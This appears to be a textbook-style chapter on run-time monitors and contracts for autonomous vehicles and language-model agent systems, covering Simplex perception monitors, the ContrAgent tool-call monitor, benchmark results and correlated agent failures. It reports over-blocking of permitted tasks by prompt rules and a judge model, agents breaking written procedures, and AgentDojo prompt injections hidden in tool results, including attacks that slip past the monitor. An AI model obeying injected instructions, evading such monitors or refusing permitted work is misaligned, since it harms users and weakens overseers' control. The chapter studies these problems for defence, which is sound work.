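Suppose the distance sensor of the vehicle approaching the wall reads 2 m too high. At a reading of 11.5 m, the switch leaves the untrusted controller in charge, although the wall is only 9.5 m away and the vehicle can no longer stop in time. If the vehicle holds its speed until the next check and then brakes, it hits the wall at almost 4 m/s. If the sensor does not detect the wall at all, the switch never acts. Desai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that position estimates are accurate and that obstacles are static and known in advance. The braking controller that Vin and colleagues proved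 correct also relies on a measured distance.

A monitor therefore removes the need to verify the controller but not the need for evidence about perception. If that evidence is statistical, a new controller can still invalidate it, as in the earlier example of hard braking.

One reply is to give the monitor its own, simpler sensor system. Perception Simplex uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that groups the measured points into objects. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

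y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 m, for example, the monitor would detect an obstacle 0.6 m high from up to 40 m away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² could then drive at almost 20 m/s and still stop in time, ignoring delays.

This monitor can detect that something is there but not whether it is in the car's lane, so it often stops the car for harmless obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, therefore let it use the lane markings that the neural network detects. In a driving simulator, they made the network's driving commands ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each case ten times:

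| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lidar monitor and lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither monitored car finished its route when the obstacle was in its lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, the monitor reported the obstacle to the planner, and the car drove around it in 29 of 39 runs.

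The results support using a separate sensor to guard against missed obstacles, but only in clear daylight, without traffic or sensor failures. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles, though it still holds if they are moving away.

Using the network's lane detection weakens the monitor's protection if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues call the additional risk marginal, but under their own formula it can be large. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. If both errors occur, the probability of an accident is 0.20 with the original monitor and 0.56 with the new one. Bansal and colleagues treat the two detections as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both come from the same neural driving system, so glare or heavy rain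 could disrupt them together.

A second reply is to allow for the largest plausible error in the distance reading. If that error is 2 m, the switch can act at a reading of 13.4 m instead of 11.4 m. This restores the proof, but the verified controller takes over more often, and someone has to justify the 2 m limit. Zheng and colleagues suggest putting error limits from conformal prediction into the perception component's contract. These limits are only statistical, and they don't help when the network misses an obstacle, because there is no distance reading to correct.

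A third reply is to detect inputs that the network is likely to misread, as TaxiNet's run-time guard does. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. Monitors can catch faults that engineers have anticipated. Farrell and colleagues report that monitors detected the faults researchers injected in the study of the robot arm for capturing space debris. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to catch because nobody can list them in advance. Bansal and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee, since a network may be confident and wrong. Even a correct warning is useful only if the machine can do something safe without the estimate, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop as a car often can.

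## Do contracts work for systems built from language-model agents?

A language-model agent is another component that nobody can verify. It combines a language model with tools, such as a database query or a payment service, and calls them repeatedly until its task is finished. In the warehouse study, a language model only chose the robot's controller, but here the model itself acts. The software that runs the agent can record every tool call exactly, so a monitor for the agent, unlike one for a car, doesn't depend on a camera to know what the agent is doing.

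Suppose an online shop handles refunds with a chain of three agents. The first summarizes the customer's email. The second reads the summary, checks the shop's policy and issues a refund. The third writes a confirmation. The agents and their tools are the nodes of the component graph, and the messages between them are the edges.

This graph differs from the braking car's in four ways. Its edges carry natural language, and a program cannot check "the customer seems to want a refund" the way it can check "within 2 m". An agent given the same instructions can produce different plans on different runs. The tools have hidden state. For example, another program may already have refunded the order, and the second agent's call would look the same. The company that provides the language model may also replace it. If all three agents use that model, one replacement changes three nodes at once, even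 though the shop has changed nothing.

### Contracts over tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts. Two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

The trace is the sequence of the agent's actions, each with its arguments and, once available, its result. Contracts describe the trace using a fixed list of tests that need no language model, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most $42" or "the agent has made at most two transfers". Assumptions may refer only to things determined by the agent's environment, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. Guarantees may also refer to the agent's own calls.

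Temporal logic combines these tests into rules about the order of events. "No refund before a policy check" becomes

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

where U means "until" and G means "always". Either no refund happens until the agent has checked the policy, or no refund ever happens. ContrAgent translates the formula into an automaton with three states. It starts in "unchecked". A policy check moves it to "cleared", where refunds are allowed, while a refund in the "unchecked" state moves it to "violated", which it can never leave. Counts and totals stay outside the automaton, which would otherwise need a state for every possible value.

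When the agent proposes a call, ContrAgent evaluates the tests and computes the next state of every contract. If the call would permanently violate a contract, ContrAgent blocks it by default and returns the reason to the agent, for example that it must check the policy first. Otherwise the tool runs, and ContrAgent checks the result before the agent receives it.

An agent cannot violate a rule such as "every refund eventually gets a confirmation" before the session ends, because the confirmation may still come. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent of such obligations at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still does not meet them.

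ContrAgent also checks whether at least one trace can satisfy all the contracts together. As with the students' microwave contracts, this check is not enough, because an agent could still reach a point where the rules block every useful call.

### Results on four benchmarks

SOPBench tests whether an agent follows written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it is correctly kept from completing. With the model gemini-2.5-flash, Xiao and colleagues got these averages:

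| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The two alternatives were about as safe but blocked or refused many permitted tasks. The benchmark suits ContrAgent because the benchmark's procedures are explicit constraints that translate directly into contracts. A company whose rules exist only as prose would first have to formalize them.

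The second benchmark, AgentDojo, hides an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent blocks a call with outside effects if its target, such as a payee, came from a tool result and was neither named by the user nor on a list of legitimate targets. On recorded runs from 22 models, this reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because they only changed the agent's written answer.

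The AgentDojo result probably overstates what a deployed monitor would achieve. The evaluation took some of the legitimate targets from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which a real user would not have. It also replayed old runs, so it could not show what the agents would have done after a block. A version that learned its contracts from the attacks reached 1.7%, but it was tested on those same attacks.

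R-Judge is a set of 571 records of past agent behaviour, some of them unsafe. ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its warnings were correct. The records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant rather than which tools the agent had called.

The last benchmark, τ²-bench, normally scores only whether a customer-service task ends with the right entries in a database. Xiao and colleagues added 37 rules from the written policies and required each task to succeed four times in a row without a violation. Claude 3.7 then scored 0% in all three areas, compared with 25% to 60% on outcomes alone. Nearly all of this drop comes from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, Claude scored 59%, 26% and 19%. Other violations seem more serious. In 46% of its successful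 telecom runs, for example, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

### What the tool calls do not show

A program can check the order, number and arguments of tool calls exactly, as long as the software reports them correctly. It cannot check in the same way whether a summary is faithful. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel came late, but the first agent writes in its summary that the parcel came broken. The second agent then checks the policy for broken goods, gets approval and refunds $40, which keeps every contract about its tool calls even though the refund is wrong.

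Hidden state also limits the checks. The 37 rules for τ²-bench exclude any that depend on facts in the database. A contract could require the agent to query the database before acting, but the answer may be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

The shop can turn part of the summary into something a program can check. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose checkpoints called symbolic seams on the edges between components. Each seam has a declared format for the data that crosses it, a numbered version of the rules the data must meet, and a log of each decision. In the refund chain, the first agent would have to fill in an order number, an amount, a reason and a quotation from the email. The seam could confirm that the order exists and that the quotation appears word for word in the email. This would catch an invented quotation but not a genuine one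 that is misleading.

Schuler and colleagues present this as an untested design and a research agenda. *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler's doctoral plan, describes a tool called seamKIT and two trials, one of them with a language-model assistant in a company, but the tool has yet to be built and the trials have yet to be run. The plan separates properties that a monitor can check directly, such as the age of a reading, from those that need statistical evidence, such as whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The faithfulness of a summary is a property of the second kind. A team can estimate an error rate by having people rate a sample of summaries, or it can ask another language model to judge them, but then it needs evidence that this model judges accurately.

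### Contracts that allow some failures

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* defines a contract for components that will sometimes fail. It divides the rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if, whenever the contract's preconditions hold at the start of a session:

- with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the session
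- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1, k = 3 and 20 soft rules, the agent may break up to two soft rules at a time indefinitely. If it breaks a third, it must recover within three turns. The probability that it meets these soft-rule requirements must be at least 95%, and so must the probability that it keeps all the hard rules.

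The first version of the framework multiplied the agents' probabilities to get a probability for the whole chain, which assumes the agents fail independently. The second version tests this assumption. Its three independent researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 retail and finance tasks through chains of two agents. Ordinary code, not a language model, scored the results. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b and failed on 38% to 39% of the tasks, while the second agent's model varied. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

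| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 59.7% |
| ministral-8b, same company | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 48.1% |
| gemma-3-12b-it, another company | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 58.3% |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap may arise because the first agent passes bad work to the second. But in another design, two agents that used the same model and never saw each other's output still had an overlap of 83% to 85%. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference. Even with gemma, the overlap was 79%, presumably in part because some tasks are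 hard for every model.

Shared failures are dangerous mainly when one agent is a backup for the other, as with the backup computers on Ariane 501. Two agents using the same model both fail on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% predicted for independent agents. When a task requires both agents to succeed, the same-model pair does better than predicted, succeeding on 59.7% of tasks instead of 38%. A shop that has one agent review another's refunds should therefore not count a second copy of the same model as an independent check.

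### A bound without independence

The union bound guarantees nothing for three agents that each succeed on 60% of tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* improves on this bound by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same task.

Suppose each pair of these agents succeeds together on 46.5% of tasks. The first agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, so it succeeds while the second fails on 60 − 46.5 = 13.5%, and succeeds while the third fails on the same share. Those two sets of tasks may overlap, so all three agents succeed on at least 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of tasks. For larger groups, a linear program finds the lowest rate of joint success consistent with the measurements, which are entered as confidence intervals to account for the limited number of tests.

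On 717 tasks with four agents that used the same model, measurements of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on the rate at which all four succeed. Adding measurements of groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%. The observed rate was 53.3%. Because all four agents had worked on the same tasks, counting their joint successes directly would have given a lower bound of about 50%. The method is therefore mainly useful when a team has tested parts of a system together but never the whole.

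The researchers warn against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead. They simulated a case where such a model matched every single and pairwise rate but did not match the triple rates. Its nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks each, and in only 1% of trials with 2,000 tasks each, because the additional data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

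### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. Before the robot moves, a program can check whether its plan follows the instructions and the home's rules. The robot can learn only from its sensors whether it is certified for its surroundings, since a room may be closed for a medical procedure. Collisions depend on the robot's movements, which can be monitored only as they happen.

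The paper assigns each question to a layer with its own contract, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. It argues that a design merging the first two layers would have to judge the surroundings before observing them, or let the robot start before anyone has approved the plan. Merging the last two would leave the controller with no settled verdict about the surroundings to rely on. A design that merged the first and last would still have to perform their checks at different times, so they would remain separate stages under one name.

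The first part of this argument is convincing. The same plan can be safe when the room is open and unsafe when it is closed, so checking the plan alone cannot tell the two cases apart. This is a good reason not to rely only on filtering a language model's text.

The case for exactly three layers is weaker. The braking car's proof is a worst-case guarantee made in advance, and the surveillance drone's worst-case monitor seldom had to take over, yet Bensalem and colleagues dismiss such guarantees as too conservative for practical use. The surroundings can change while the robot moves, so the second check has to continue alongside the third, as it does in their design. If a single program that performs all the checks counts as three hidden layers, the argument establishes when the checks must happen, but not how many components must perform them. It is unclear what the third layer would do in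 a refund agent, which makes no physical movements.

The paper has no experiments, and its numerical example contains errors. It assumes that the three layers work with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so by the union bound all three work with probability at least 0.77. It then adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, 0.02 for each of the three pairs, and calls the result, 0.83, a lower bound. That figure is an upper bound, because adding all three overlaps counts the runs on which every layer fails as successes. The paper's own exact formula gives 0.826. Adding only two of the overlaps would give a valid lower bound of 0.81.

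A second formula, also supposed to be exact, multiplies together each layer's probability of working given that the earlier layers worked, and gives 0.857. The results differ because their inputs conflict. The second layer's conditional probability of 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together on 4.3% of runs, not 2%. The errors do not affect the argument about the order of the checks, but they make these figures unsuitable as a template for a safety calculation.

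### Replacing the language model

Xiao and colleagues tested a replacement directly. They exchanged gemini-2.5-flash for the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite on SOPBench and kept the same contracts.

| | gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, no rules | 32% | 27% |
| Safety, rules in the prompt | 94% | 45% |
| Safety, ContrAgent | 98% | 98% |
| Success, ContrAgent | 90% | 68% |

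The contracts enforced by the monitor still held, but the rules in the prompt lost much of their effect. As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor protects safety but not progress. A shop whose system contract requires it to complete 85% of permitted refunds would have to reject the new model, even though it was equally safe.

The researchers also replayed the contracts on recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of the models, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5%. But they caught only 75% of the unsafe runs overall, and 55% of those from gemini-2.5-flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% safety in the live test of that model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed cases to rules that their contracts don't cover. A monitor can enforce the same contracts on every model, but a new model may make different mistakes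 and break rules that have no contract.

Statistical contracts are less portable. In the two-agent experiment, replacing the second agent's mistral-small-24b with ministral-8b raised the agent's failure rate from 37% to 51%. With gemma, the rate stayed at 37%. A contract that allowed failures on up to 40% of tasks would have held with gemma but not with ministral-8b, and only new tests could show this. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* limits each certificate to the model versions, mix of tasks and component graph for which the team obtained it. Bensalem and colleagues say that their contracts' structure carries over to a new model, but that the team has to re-estimate the probabilities.

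Replacing one agent can also change the results of another that stays the same. When mistral-small-24b filled both roles, the second agent failed on 37.2% of tasks. When grok-4.5 replaced the first agent, the second, still mistral-small-24b, failed on 5.9% of 1,901 tasks. The researchers attribute the drop to the second agent receiving better work, which made its job easier. A worse first agent could raise the second agent's failure rate.

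Symbolic seams are meant to limit retesting to the replaced component and the contracts next to it. But the messages between agents can keep the same format while the errors in them change, so this limited retesting may miss faults. Schuler recognizes this problem and wants to measure how many faults it misses.

An assurance case could help a team track what to retest. It is a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. If the team stores the case as a graph of assertions about components, they can follow the links from a replaced model to every claim that relied on that model. The graph adds no evidence, and it shows only the dependencies that somebody has entered. In the last example, it would need a link from the first agent's model to the second agent's test results. Without that link, the team would keep using a failure rate of 37% for an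 agent that now fails on 6% of tasks.
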